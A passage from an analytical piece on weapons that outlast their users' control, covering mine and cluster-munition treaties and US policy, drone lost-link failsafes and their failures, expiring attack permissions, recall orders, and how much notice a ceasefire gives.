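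The Protocol provides for no inspections, and no state can demand a sample of another's mines to test whether they meet the technical requirements. Parties meet once a year and submit national reports, which include the steps they have taken to meet those requirements. For the November 2025 meeting, 66 of the 107 parties filed a report, according to the United Nations' *Draft final document* (2025). Of the five states that had declared a deferral, only Pakistan did not file one. The conference asked its experts to consider how to get more parties to report.

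States can also interpret the duties in ways that postpone them indefinitely. Parties must clear their mines, or keep them fenced and guarded, once "active hostilities" end. South Korea declared in 2001 that it understands this to mean when a peace regime replaces the armistice on the peninsula. Under this reading, the duty has still not taken effect, although the armistice dates from 1953 and there has been no full-scale war since.

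In 2011 CCW members also tried to agree on a protocol for cluster munitions. Most states with large stockpiles had not joined the 2008 Convention, and the protocol would have given them separate rules. The United Nations' *Draft Protocol on Cluster Munitions* (2011) would have let states keep weapons made since 1980 if these met the standards in an annex. If they did not, a state could defer the ban on using them for eight years and then for four more. During that time it could still use them to defend its territory or honour existing security agreements if a top commander approved.

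The draft was also more lenient about back-ups than the 1996 rules for mines. It only required states to "endeavour" to add a self-deactivating feature to submunitions with a self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism, and only for types developed after the protocol took effect. The draft would therefore apparently have kept weapons like the M85 legal. It provided for annual reports but not inspections.

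The conference ended on 25 November without an agreement. About fifty states objected to the text, many because they thought a weaker treaty would make the weapons they had just banned respectable again. Supporters replied that the protocol would cover most of the world's cluster munitions, which the Convention did not. The Convention kept its standard, but the United States, Russia, China and other states outside it still have no treaty limit on how many duds their cluster munitions may leave. Mines Action Canada reports that the *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026*, an annual survey by campaigners, lists 18 countries that still make cluster munitions or reserve the right to do so, none of which is a party to the Convention.

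### American policy up to 2026

The United States set its own limit. In June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed a policy that, after the end of 2018, American forces would no longer use cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. They had ten years to replace their stocks, but self-destruct fuzes had not brought the failure rate of existing bomblets below 1%, and new artillery submunitions were not ready in time.

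In November 2017 Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced the policy, whose limit the United States had been unable to meet. The new policy still set standards for new purchases, but it removed the deadline and let commanders keep approving the use of the old weapons until better ones replaced them. The United States later gave some of these weapons to Ukraine, announcing at least seven transfers of cluster munitions between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

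The XM1208 is meant to be the more reliable replacement. The contract with the Israeli company Tomer has a ceiling of $829.1 million, about four times the amount first reported. The Center for International Policy's *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy* calls the contract the Pentagon's largest recorded weapons purchase from Israel.

American policy on mines has gone back and forth between presidents, but one rule has survived since January 2011. As Just Security explains, US forces may use only anti-personnel mines that both self-destruct and self-deactivate. The disagreement is over where they may use them:

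| Year | President | Where US forces could use anti-personnel mines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | Obama | Korean Peninsula only |
| 2020 | Trump | Anywhere |
| 2022 | Biden | Korean Peninsula only |
| 2025 | Trump | Anywhere |

Obama's policy also ended production and purchases, as the Stimson Center notes. A Defense Department spokesperson expected the existing mines to start declining after about ten years and to be "completely unusable" ten years after that. That forecast put the start of the decline around 2024, the year the United States decided to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

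The Department of Defense defended the 2020 policy by arguing that mines were a "vital tool" against a larger enemy force early in a war, and that giving them up would put American soldiers at risk. It also promised that self-destruction and self-deactivation would prevent the mines from threatening civilians "after a conflict ends". A timer cannot guarantee this, because a ceasefire may come before the mines self-destruct, which the policy allowed to take up to 30 days.

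Biden reversed the policy in June 2022 and ordered the destruction of all anti-personnel mines not needed for South Korea's defence (The Washington Times, 2022). In November 2024 he approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which US officials said was needed to slow Russian advances (Mutalov, 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*). State Department spokesman Matthew Miller said that unexploded mines "become inert" within two weeks (The Moscow Times, 2024). Two weeks is roughly the longest timer setting, but a mine whose timer fails may stay live until its battery runs down months later.

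In a memo dated 2 December 2025, the Pentagon announced that President Trump had rescinded Biden's policy and ordered a new one within 90 days (Department of War, 2025). Until then, an interim policy sets no geographic limits, lets regional commanders decide when to use mines, and stops the destruction of old mines unless they are inoperable or unsafe.

The interim policy is stricter than Amended Protocol II in one respect, because it applies the 30-day limit and the back-up requirement to every American mine, including anti-vehicle mines and those laid by hand. But it sets no maximum failure rate for these additional types. It directs the services to keep monitoring how reliably their stockpiled mines self-destruct and self-deactivate, but does not require them to publish the results. It also encourages them to buy systems that soldiers can switch on when a threat approaches and off when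 it has passed.

The 90 days ended on 2 March 2026, and no final policy appears to have been published since. If American aircraft dropped the anti-tank Gator mines that experts identified near Shiraz that month, the interim rules therefore applied to them.

### The withdrawals since 2024

Lithuania was the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It gave notice in September 2024, and its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025 (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025*, 2025). At least 47 countries condemned the decision. No other state had left by the time members prepared for their September 2026 review conference. A paper for that conference mentions one withdrawal and slower accessions (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026).

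Lithuania cited self-destruct mechanisms as part of its case for leaving the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Norwegian People's Aid gives Lithuania's notice of withdrawal as an example of claims that cluster munitions have seen "significant advancements" since 2008 and that better safety and self-destruct mechanisms now "minimize humanitarian concerns". Little public evidence supports these claims, and there is no public field failure rate for the M99. Lithuania could have bought BONUS or SMArt 155 shells without leaving the Convention, but they are designed to hit individual vehicles and would not help much against infantry spread over a wide area.

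The Mine Ban Treaty has lost five members. In March 2025, ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving, and Finland's prime minister did the same in April, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). All five countries gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as the reason. The Baltic states had left by the end of 2025, Finland left early in 2026, and Poland was the last to leave, on 20 February. Global Rift counts 162 remaining members.

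Claims about self-destruction seem to have mattered much less here. The five governments argued that their neighbour uses mines and that they might need them too, an argument that doesn't depend on whether mines have timers. Lower failure rates would probably not have kept them in the treaty, and higher ones might not have either.

The treaty does not let a country withdraw while it is at war, so in July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The other members rejected this in December, on the grounds that the treaty has no provision for suspension. UN News (2025) reported indications of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, including mines apparently delivered by drone.

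The five states that left the Ottawa Convention are still parties to Amended Protocol II, so they are now bound by a reliability requirement instead of a ban. Any anti-personnel mines they scatter from aircraft or artillery must self-destruct and self-deactivate. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines again. Mines they lay by hand along the border do not need a timer or a battery that runs down, provided they mark, fence and guard the area.

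## Treating loss of contact as a signal to stop

Users can rarely communicate with a mine or bomblet once it has left its dispenser, so its timer runs whether or not they still want the weapon to work. Most drones, however, have a radio link, and their designers can program them to stop, land or turn back when they no longer receive their operator's signals. Engineers call this condition a lost link.

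### How a drone detects silence

An operator may send no commands for several minutes because the drone is doing what it should, so the control station also sends a short routine message, called a heartbeat, typically about once a second. Each heartbeat restarts a clock in the drone's autopilot. If the clock reaches a set limit, the time-out, the autopilot starts a pre-programmed response called a failsafe.

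The default time-out is five seconds in *GCS Failsafe*, from the manual for the free autopilot program ArduPilot, and 60 seconds in *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, from the manual of the drone manufacturer DeltaQuad. At 100 km/h, a drone covers about 140 metres in five seconds and 1.7 km in 60. With a short time-out, a brief dropout can abort a flight, for example when a wing blocks the antenna.

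ArduPilot lists ordinary causes of a lost link, such as a loose wire or an operator switching off the station, and the autopilot cannot distinguish these from jamming.

Heartbeats can also continue when nobody is in control. On ArduPilot's forum, a user called Corrado described a drone whose second onboard computer was generating its own heartbeats, so the autopilot never detected that the radio link to the ground had failed. Changing one setting fixed it. A frozen control program can cause a similar problem if another part of the software keeps sending heartbeats. MAVSDK's *Heartbeat Watchdog* describes a feature that stops the heartbeats in that case, but it is off by default. Even with the feature on, heartbeats can continue after the operator has left the room, because they show only that a program is running.

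### What the drone does next

PX4, a free autopilot, lets users choose how an aircraft responds to loss of contact. According to its *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, the options are holding position, returning, landing, switching off the motors, terminating the flight and doing nothing. Some autopilots respond in stages. According to ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*, a plane that loses its radio-control signal first circles by default, because turning may bring the signal back. If the signal returns, the plane resumes its flight.

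Several of these responses depend on knowing the drone's position, which usually comes from GPS or another satellite system. Satellite signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so they are easy to jam. An enemy can also spoof them by transmitting false signals that make the autopilot calculate the wrong position. Spoofing can be worse than jamming because the autopilot may not detect a fault.

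| Response to a lost link | Drawback with working GPS | Without reliable GPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | Nobody can call off the attack | Errors build up, and the drone may cross a border |
| Hold position | It runs out of fuel or battery, perhaps still within range of the jammer | It drifts, by 9 km in half an hour in a wind of 5 metres per second |
| Return | It may bring a live warhead back to its crew | It may fly to the wrong place |
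| Land | The enemy may capture it | It can still descend, but not to a chosen place |
| Destroy itself | Any jammer can destroy it | A timer still works, but a trigger for leaving an area may not |

Armies that jam control links often jam satellite navigation too, so the event that triggers a drone's return flight can also remove the information it needs to fly back. A single cause likewise disabled both fuzes in the M85 bomblet. If several failsafes trigger together, PX4 uses the most severe response, so the drone lands instead of returning. Landing is a reasonable priority for a drone carrying a camera, but less so for one carrying a warhead over a town.

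None of the flight responses necessarily stops an attack, either. A weapon that selects its own targets could still attack on the way home unless its software also locks the warhead or missiles.

### Aircraft that did not turn back

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes after it took off from Patuxent River in Maryland. It should have returned to base, but it flew some 37 km in the wrong direction and entered restricted airspace around Washington. It was about 64 km from the city, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. The operators switched to another control station, restored the link and landed the helicopter.

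FlightGlobal (2010) reported that the Navy blamed a "software anomaly" and developed a correction. According to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), a command apparently arrived just as the helicopter was about to start its lost-link routine and cancelled the routine. Testing a failsafe by switching off the transmitter would be unlikely to reveal this fault, because no command arrives after that. A jammed link may cut in and out, so a command is more likely to arrive at the wrong moment in war than in a simple test.

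A year earlier, on 13 September 2009, an armed American MQ-9 Reaper stopped responding to its controllers over Afghanistan and flew towards Tajikistan. After repeated attempts to regain control, the Air Force sent an F-15E fighter, which hit the drone's engine with a missile. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), the controller then regained the link at the last minute and steered the drone into a mountain. The U.S. Air Force's announcement, *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, does not explain why control was lost or why the aircraft stayed on its course. The case shows that a lost-link routine can fail on an armed aircraft, but designers cannot tell what to fix without knowing the cause.

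In 2017 an unarmed US Army Shadow drone flew even further. It lost its connection soon after launch from Fort Huachuca in Arizona and flew about 1,000 km outside the Army's control, according to Stars and Stripes' *Questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US*. The Army searched near the base and concluded that the drone had probably disintegrated, but it turned up a week later in a tree in Colorado. Paul Scharre, an analyst of autonomous weapons, said in The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL, ends up crashing into tree* (2017) that a soldier who got lost at Fort Huachuca would not keep going to Colorado.

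Other cases are harder to interpret. On 10 July 2011, the Air Force lost contact with an MQ-1B Predator that was carrying a Hellfire missile over Afghanistan. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* found that the aircraft had not flown its emergency mission, the route home that the crew programs in advance. But controllers began looking for it on radar within three minutes of losing the link and found nothing, so it may have already crashed. If so, the accident caused the lost link, and the aircraft crashed before the emergency mission could start. Nobody found the wreckage or, presumably, the missile.

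The Air Force lost two more Predators in this way within two weeks in 2017. Air Combat Command reported that the first loss, on 21 August, was most likely caused by the failure of the aircraft's primary control module. If that module also ran the emergency mission, a single fault disabled both the link and its back-up. The second Predator disappeared on 4 September, one minute after a new crew took over. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* concluded that the crew had lost the link and failed to restore it "for unknown reasons".

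### What the accident counts leave out

The Washington Post counted 418 major crashes of American military drones between September 2001 and the end of 2013, 194 of them in the most severe class, according to AFP's *More than 400 US military drones lost in crashes* (2014). The Post's article, as carried in the Daily Herald, reported that links had been disrupted or lost in more than a quarter of the worst crashes. If "worst" refers to the 194, that is at least 49 crashes in about 12 years. Drone Wars' *Accidents Will Happen* (2019) lists just over 250 crashes of large military drones from 2009 to 2018.

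These figures do not give a failure rate for lost-link routines, because they don't include the total number of lost links, counting those where the drone circled for a minute and carried on. The Register calls such losses routine and says that operators almost always regain control soon afterwards. If drones lost their links 50,000 times in those years, 49 crashes would be about one in 1,000. With 5,000 losses, the rate would be about one in 100.

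The crash count is also a poor measure of the risk during a ceasefire. A drone that crashes has stopped attacking, although its missile may still be dangerous. The Fire Scout, the Reaper and the Shadow are more worrying because they kept flying, and a crash count would not include the Fire Scout or the Shadow, which ended up in Colorado, until they hit something.

### The drones over the Baltic states

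Since 2025, Ukrainian attack drones on their way to Russia have strayed into Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. These incidents are useful evidence about navigation, but nobody has shown that a lost link caused any of them. A drone that flies a programmed route to fixed coordinates does not need a link.

The first Ukrainian drone entered Estonia in August 2025, according to OSW's *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026). In March 2026, drones probably aimed at Russian Baltic ports crashed in all three Baltic states, and one hit the chimney of an Estonian power plant. On 7 May, two more hit an empty fuel depot in Latvia. Latvia's defence minister resigned, and the dispute eventually brought down the governing coalition, DW reported. Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, put the number of drones that had entered Estonian airspace at 39 in Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian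 drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026), published on 2 December. They came on 12 different days, and six fell on Estonian territory.

Russian interference with satellite navigation is the most likely explanation for many of these flights. The commander of Estonia's armed forces pointed to it in ERR's *EDF commander*. Ukraine's foreign minister went further, saying Russia had deliberately diverted the drones that hit Latvia, according to C4ISRNET's *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (2026). Ukraine has an obvious interest in blaming Russia, though. Herem also listed human and technical errors in planning the routes as possible causes, and had no confirmed explanation for a drone that crossed Lithuania and Latvia into Estonia on 11 November. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*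 (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reported at least four stray drones that night.

Herem added that Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against targets near Estonia in this period. If that means at least 2,000, fewer than 2% entered Estonian airspace, but those were enough to set off public alerts and send fighter jets into the air.

In May, Herem's predecessor, Hanno Pevkur, discussed with Ukraine a remedy using "kill switches" that would destroy a drone "remotely and automatically" if it left its course (RBC-Ukraine, *Ukraine proposes expert mission to Baltic states following drone incidents*, 2026). The drone can be destroyed remotely only if the link still works. Automatic destruction depends on the drone's true position, and a spoofed drone may calculate that it is exactly on its route while it is flying over Estonia.

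Engineers could compare the drone's position according to satellite navigation with readings from its own motion sensors and trigger the charge if the two disagree. This would catch some spoofing, but Russia could then destroy drones by transmitting false signals. A timer is harder to interfere with. If a flight should take five hours, the timer could destroy the drone after five and a half. This would not have kept the drones out of Estonia, where most stayed only a few minutes, but it would limit how long a drone could keep flying.

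### Permission that expires

A time-limited authorization is permission to attack that expires unless the operator renews it. It differs from an ordinary failsafe because a person has to do something to keep the attack going, whereas a control station can send heartbeats by itself. If a ceasefire begins while the link is working, the heartbeats continue, but the permission runs out as soon as the operator stops renewing it. The procedure has four steps:

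1. Issue: the operator sends a permission that specifies the targets, the area and the expiry time. The weapon checks a digital signature, so that an enemy cannot forge one.
2. Renew: before the permission expires, the operator decides whether the attack should continue and, if so, sends a new one.
3. Expire: if no valid renewal arrives, the weapon's own clock ends the permission.
4. Stop: the weapon locks its warhead or missiles and stops searching for targets. It then returns, lands or destroys itself.

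The American MOPMS minefield works in a similar way, since its mines destroy themselves unless soldiers extend the time.

Scharre (2016) explains in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the damage an autonomous system can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how long a failure lasts before someone corrects it. In the worst case, a weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. The length of the weapon's permission matters because its expiry limits how long a failure can continue, even if nobody notices it.

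Suppose a permission lasts ten minutes and the operator renews it every minute. If the operator stops renewing it when a ceasefire begins, the weapon can still attack for nine to ten minutes. In that time, a drone flying at 150 km/h could cover up to 25 km.

Frequent renewals protect against random dropouts. If each message independently had a 50% chance of getting through, ten in a row would fail only once in 1,024 attempts. But a jammer that runs for ten minutes blocks all ten, so the failures are no longer independent and this calculation doesn't apply.

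The clock should not take its time from GPS, because a spoofer could set it back and extend the permission. An ordinary quartz clock is accurate enough, since it typically drifts by no more than a few seconds a day. Habit is a harder problem, because an operator who renews 20 permissions a minute will soon do it without thinking. If a program renews them instead, the renewal becomes another heartbeat signal, with no human decision behind it.

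### Bombers that turned back by default

In the late 1950s, the United States adopted a rule for its nuclear bombers that silence meant stop. Under this rule, known first as "fail-safe" and later as "positive control", Strategic Air Command could launch its bombers on a warning of attack. The crews flew to a set point outside Soviet territory and turned back unless they received a coded order to go on. A broken radio or a false alarm therefore could not start a nuclear war by itself.

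The rule had the same weakness as a time-limited authorization. If the Soviet Union had destroyed or jammed the transmitters, the bombers would have turned back during a real war. The United States responded by adding more ways to send the order. It kept a command aircraft in the air continuously from 1961 to 1990 and built rockets that could broadcast the order from above the atmosphere.

A mistaken nuclear attack would be so catastrophic that this expense was easy to justify. It is harder to justify for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars. A bomber crew also had to receive its order only once, while a renewable permission has to get through repeatedly. Once crews had received the order, they no longer treated silence as a signal to stop, so the rule protected against starting a war by accident but not against continuing one.

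### The case for flying on without a link

The main objection to making weapons stop when they lose contact is that an enemy could disable an army's weapons by jamming their communications. This is a practical concern in the war in Ukraine, where both sides use large numbers of small drones that a pilot steers by watching video from an on-board camera. The link often fails in the last few hundred metres before the target, because the drone drops behind trees or hills and comes close to the jammers protecting the target.

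Developers therefore added onboard target tracking. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone's computer uses the camera images to steer towards it even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army needs one or two drones per hit at a 75% success rate, compared with nearly seven at 15%. A drone that broke off its attack whenever the video failed would lose most of this gain.

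Some solutions to jamming do not require the drone to make any more decisions. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer cannot affect, though it limits their range and can snag or break. Others compare camera images of the ground with stored maps to navigate without satellites. Drones that navigate better are less likely to stray into another country, such as Estonia, so some of the technology that lets drones keep flying without a link also makes their failsafes more reliable.

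The strength of the objection depends on how long the weapon must work alone. A drone needs perhaps 30 seconds to reach a target its pilot has marked, so a five-minute permission would easily cover the attack. The US directive on autonomy in weapons similarly distinguishes finishing an attack on a target a person has chosen from choosing a new one. Many small drones fly for less than half an hour, so a single permission at launch could cover the whole flight. Jamming would not disarm them, and the last of them would stop within 30 minutes of a ceasefire.

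Longer intervals help much less with a weapon that searches for its own targets for many hours, or a sea drone that waits for weeks. If the enemy can jam for six hours, the permission has to last longer than that, and the weapon may keep attacking for more than six hours after a ceasefire. No interval can both outlast the jamming and end soon after the fighting does, because the weapon receives no signal in either case.

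Another reply is that a commander could set a geographic limit, letting weapons attack without a link only inside a particular area, such as a stretch of the front with no civilians left in it. This would reduce the harm to other people, but it needs reliable navigation. If a drone's position could be wrong by 2 km after an hour without GPS, its software should lock the warhead 2 km before the boundary. A drone misled by fake GPS signals might not detect the error at all. The limit also would not help much with a ceasefire, since the front is where the attacks are supposed to stop.

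A weapon that loses contact can also stop attacking but continue to fly home. The army then loses a mission to a jammer, but not an aircraft. This would also have made the Reaper's flight towards Tajikistan less dangerous, assuming that the fault had not affected the lock on its missiles. One-way attack drones have to crash or destroy themselves unless they are built to land again. A jammer still protects its target for as long as it runs, so a commander under heavy jamming may prefer to switch the rule off. In PX4, "Disabled" is one of the standard settings for the response to a lost link.

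## Recall orders and ceasefires

An operator who still has a link to a weapon can send a recall order instead of waiting for the weapon's permission to expire. The order can stop the weapon within seconds of a ceasefire, or even of a rumour that one is coming. But the order must reach the weapon, and the weapon must accept it as genuine and be able to carry it out. The commander also needs a way to check whether it did.

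Recall orders are harder to deliver to weapons that wait a long time. A receiver that is always on drains the battery, so a designer might have it switch on for only one minute in every hour. The sender then has to repeat the order for at least an hour. Someone also has to know which weapons are still deployed.

A recall, like a renewed permission, needs a digital signature to protect the weapon against forged orders. It also needs a serial number or time stamp to stop the enemy from recording a genuine recall and replaying it during the next battle. But a strict check can reject a real order, a mistake that people make too. Leaflets announcing Japan's surrender reached the Japanese soldier Hiroo Onoda on the Philippine island of Lubang in 1945, but he took them for an enemy trick and held out until 1974, when his former commander came to relieve him in person.

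Some weapons cannot carry out a recall order. An artillery shell has no receiver, a drone may lack the fuel to fly home, and a frozen computer may fail to respond to any message.

A reply from the weapon's radio shows only that the message arrived. A reply is more useful if the weapon sends it after locking its warhead and checking the lock. But any reply can reveal the weapon's position to an enemy who is listening, so armies may prefer that some weapons send no reply.

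### The two generals' problem

Confirmation also has a logical limit, which computer scientists illustrate with a story about two generals. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990), two divisions of an army are on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. The divisions win if they attack together, and a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

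General A sends a messenger to General B proposing an attack at dawn. A will not attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. But B does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and A will not attack without it. A therefore has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on.

No number of messages can guarantee that both generals attack together. Suppose a plan did guarantee this and needed at least *n* delivered messages. The sender of the last message has to attack without knowing whether it arrived, so the other general must also attack even if it is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and *n* − 1 would have been enough. Repeating this step leads to a plan with no messages, in which B never hears about the attack.

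A commander who receives a genuine acknowledgement knows that the recall arrived. The weapon has no confirmation that its reply got through, but it can stop anyway. However, no procedure can guarantee a reply over an unreliable link. If none comes, the commander cannot tell whether the order or the reply was lost.

Suppose a commander recalls 1,000 weapons, and each order and each reply has a 90% chance of getting through. About 900 weapons receive the order, and the commander receives 810 replies. Of the 190 weapons not heard from, 90 have stopped and 100 are still looking for targets. If the commander sends the order three times and the losses are independent, about seven weapons are not heard from, and six of those have stopped. But if a jammer blocks 50 of the 1,000 throughout, about 57 are not heard from, and 51 of those have never received the order.

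The two generals' problem applies more directly to the ceasefire itself, if each army refuses to stop until it is certain the other will stop at the same moment. In practice, governments agree on a time and accept some risk. An army that stops firing ten minutes early usually loses much less than a general who attacks alone, who may lose a division.

### The "Battle of New Orleans" problem

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), the legal scholar Nathan Leys applies this concern to autonomous weapons. He calls it the "Battle of New Orleans" problem: a weapon that can fight without contact may keep fighting after the war has ended. His example is CAPTOR, an American sea mine that releases a torpedo at submarines it detects. If such a weapon lost contact before a ceasefire and attacked an enemy warship afterward, it could wreck the peace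 talks and make its owner's promises worthless.

On 8 January 1815, American troops under Andrew Jackson defeated a British attack on New Orleans. Negotiators in Ghent had signed a peace treaty on 24 December, but the news had not yet crossed the Atlantic. Under Article 1 of the treaty, hostilities would cease only once both sides had ratified it, and they did not exchange ratifications until 17 February. Leys is therefore not quite right that the battle took place in peacetime, and Jackson would have had no duty to stop even if he had known about the signing.

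The negotiators of the Treaty of Ghent, which ended the War of 1812, knew that orders would travel slowly, so Article 2 set grace periods for captures at sea, from 12 days off most of the North American coast to 120 days in the most distant waters. On 30 June 1815, 133 days after the exchange of ratifications, the American warship *Peacock* met the *Nautilus*, a brig of the British East India Company, in the Sunda Strait. The British commander told the Americans that the war was over, but the American captain had no reason to believe him and suspected a trick. He demanded that the brig lower its flag and opened fire when it did not, killing several of its crew.

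Leys proposes two safeguards. The first is a "jus ad bellum switch", named after the law on when states may use force. It would need only a very weak link, because it only has to transmit whether the war is still on. In Leys's example, a navy that has lost its satellites uses very low frequency (VLF) radio to reach its uncrewed submarines. The second is an "auto-off" function for weapons that have lost all contact. After, say, 72 hours without confirmation that hostilities continue, the weapon would stop hunting and switch to a defensive setting. This is a form of time-limited authorization with a long interval. If the link failed an hour before a ceasefire, the submarine could go on hunting for almost three days after the ceasefire began.

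VLF radio is well suited to delivering a recall order because it penetrates perhaps 10 to 20 metres of sea water. Leys also suggests that the submarine could report back over the emergency link, but VLF waves are more than 10 km long and require an enormous antenna to transmit. A small submarine could therefore receive the order but not answer it on the same link, so the navy would have to send the recall without confirmation that it had arrived.

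Neither safeguard makes the weapon stand down completely, because in the defensive setting it may still fire at what it judges to be an immediate and overwhelming threat. A submarine that meets a destroyer after a ceasefire would have to guess whether the destroyer is going to attack. Elsewhere in the same article, Leys argues for a better rule, that swarms of uncrewed weapons should absorb the first blow unless human lives are at risk. His reason, that robots are worth less than people, also applies to a single uncrewed submarine, so it should hold its fire even if it may be sunk.

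Leys considers the objection that an enemy could hack the switch. He replies that navies already face a similar problem when they send launch codes to nuclear submarines, and that a military without secure communications would probably lose anyway. He concedes that a weapon might not fire when an attack would be legal and useful, but points out that not attacking breaks no law, while attacking during a ceasefire may. This is a good argument about legality, but a military could still lose a battle because its weapons switched themselves off.

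### Mines with a remote control

Some mines can already be recalled. The original Protocol II of 1980 allowed scatterable mines if the users could accurately record their location or if each mine had an effective neutralizing mechanism. This mechanism could destroy the mine or make it harmless, either automatically or by remote control, when the mine was no longer useful.

Amended Protocol II, the 1996 version, requires scatterable anti-personnel mines to destroy and deactivate themselves, and no longer allows remote control as a substitute. This seems sensible, since an army that retreats in a hurry is likely to leave its mines behind and move out of radio range.

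The American MOPMS mine system has both timers and remote control. According to the US Army's 1998 field manual on mines, one hand-held controller can operate up to 15 dispensers, with 21 mines in each, from 300 to 1,000 metres away. Soldiers without a controller can launch the mines by wire, but they cannot then extend the timers or detonate the mines early.

Spider, a newer American system, goes further by leaving the decision to fire to a soldier. When someone touches one of its tripwires, a soldier at a control station receives an alert and decides whether to fire a small grenade. The soldier can also switch the system off to let friendly troops through. If the link fails, nobody can fire the grenades, so the system becomes inactive without a recall. However, soldiers have to stay nearby and keep watch, and an enemy who jams the link can walk through. Spider is therefore a poor replacement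 for mines that aircraft drop far behind enemy lines.

### Missiles after launch

Operational nuclear ballistic missiles cannot be recalled after launch. Test missiles carry a destruct system so that safety officers can blow up one that veers off course. In 1990 the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed in the journal *Science & Global Security* that nuclear-armed missiles should carry a similar system, so that a government could destroy a missile after an accidental or unauthorized launch.

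A recall order would have to arrive quickly. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, but it releases its warheads well before the flight ends. After that, a receiver on the rocket can no longer stop them, so a later recall would require a receiver in every warhead.

The main objection is that an enemy could send the signal and destroy the missiles during a real war. An enemy who tried to guess a random 128-bit code, at a billion tries per second for the whole half hour, would have less than a one in a trillion trillion chance of success. But a spy could steal the codes, or the receivers could have an unnoticed flaw. Giving each missile its own code would limit the damage from one stolen code, but not from the theft of the full list or from a flaw in every receiver.

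Nuclear deterrence makes this objection unusually strong. A state that merely suspects its missiles have a hidden off switch may lose confidence in them, and an enemy that believes it has the codes may be tempted to attack. The stakes are lower for drones. If an enemy steals the recall codes for a batch, the army loses those drones and has to change the codes. It may accept that risk in order to be able to stop its drones.

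### How much notice a ceasefire needs

When recall fails, expiring permissions limit how long the fighting can continue. Consider an invented example with 2,000 autonomous weapons, each of which needs a new permission every six hours. The operators stop renewing two hours before a ceasefire. A weapon that received its permission just before then can keep attacking for four hours into the ceasefire:

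overrun = length of permission − notice = 6 − 2 = 4 hours

Here, notice means the time between the last renewal and the ceasefire. The overrun is zero if the notice is at least as long as the permission. If the renewals are spread evenly over the six hours, one can also calculate how many weapons still have a valid permission when the ceasefire starts:

| Notice | Longest overrun | Weapons with permission when the ceasefire starts |
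| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 hours | 2,000 |
| 2 hours | 4 hours | about 1,333 |
| 4 hours | 2 hours | about 667 |
| 6 hours | None | 0 |

If the operators had renewed all the permissions just before they stopped, all 2,000 weapons would still be active with two or four hours' notice.

An army with six hours' notice of a ceasefire can keep using its weapons until the ceasefire starts. Its operators can keep renewing the weapons' permissions, provided that every new permission expires by then. They need to know the start time six hours ahead, which is plausible. The armistice of 11 November 1918 gave nearly six hours' notice, since negotiators signed it shortly after five in the morning and it took effect at eleven.

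These figures assume that every permission expires on time. If 1% do not, 20 weapons remain active after the last permission should have ended. If 10% do not, 200 remain active. More notice does not help with these weapons, which keep operating until they run out of fuel, battery power or ammunition, or until someone destroys them.

A recall order would help if it failed for different reasons than the expiry timer. Suppose 1% of the 2,000 weapons, or 20, fail to expire. If the order reaches and stops 90% of weapons, whether or not their timers work, two of those 20 remain active. But a frozen computer could keep a weapon from responding to either its timer or the order. If frozen computers caused all 20 failures, the recall would stop none of those weapons.

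### The ceasefire of April 2026

The ceasefire between the United States and Iran came with much less notice. Iran International's *Iran’s supreme leader orders all military units to cease fire* (2026), citing CNN, reports that state television read out the order to cease fire about two hours after President Trump announced the deal. If Iran had used weapons with six-hour permissions and renewed them until that broadcast, some could have attacked for up to eight hours after the announcement.

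A television broadcast is a reasonable way to deliver a recall to people, since many units can receive it at once and it is hard to fake, but it doesn't require them to confirm that they received it. Units are also harder to stop when their army has prepared them to fight without orders. The War Zone's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026) noted that many Iranian units had been fighting under decentralized command, which was meant to help them survive attacks on their leaders. Air strikes and an internet blackout had further weakened central control, and Iran warned that word of the ceasefire would take time to reach its units.

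The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Bahrain, Israel, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates warned of incoming Iranian missiles shortly after the ceasefire announcement. The fire paused, then apparently resumed. An Israeli military spokesperson told Fox News that Iran had launched missiles after the ceasefire took effect, and the White House press secretary said that ceasefires sometimes take time to be "fully effectuated".

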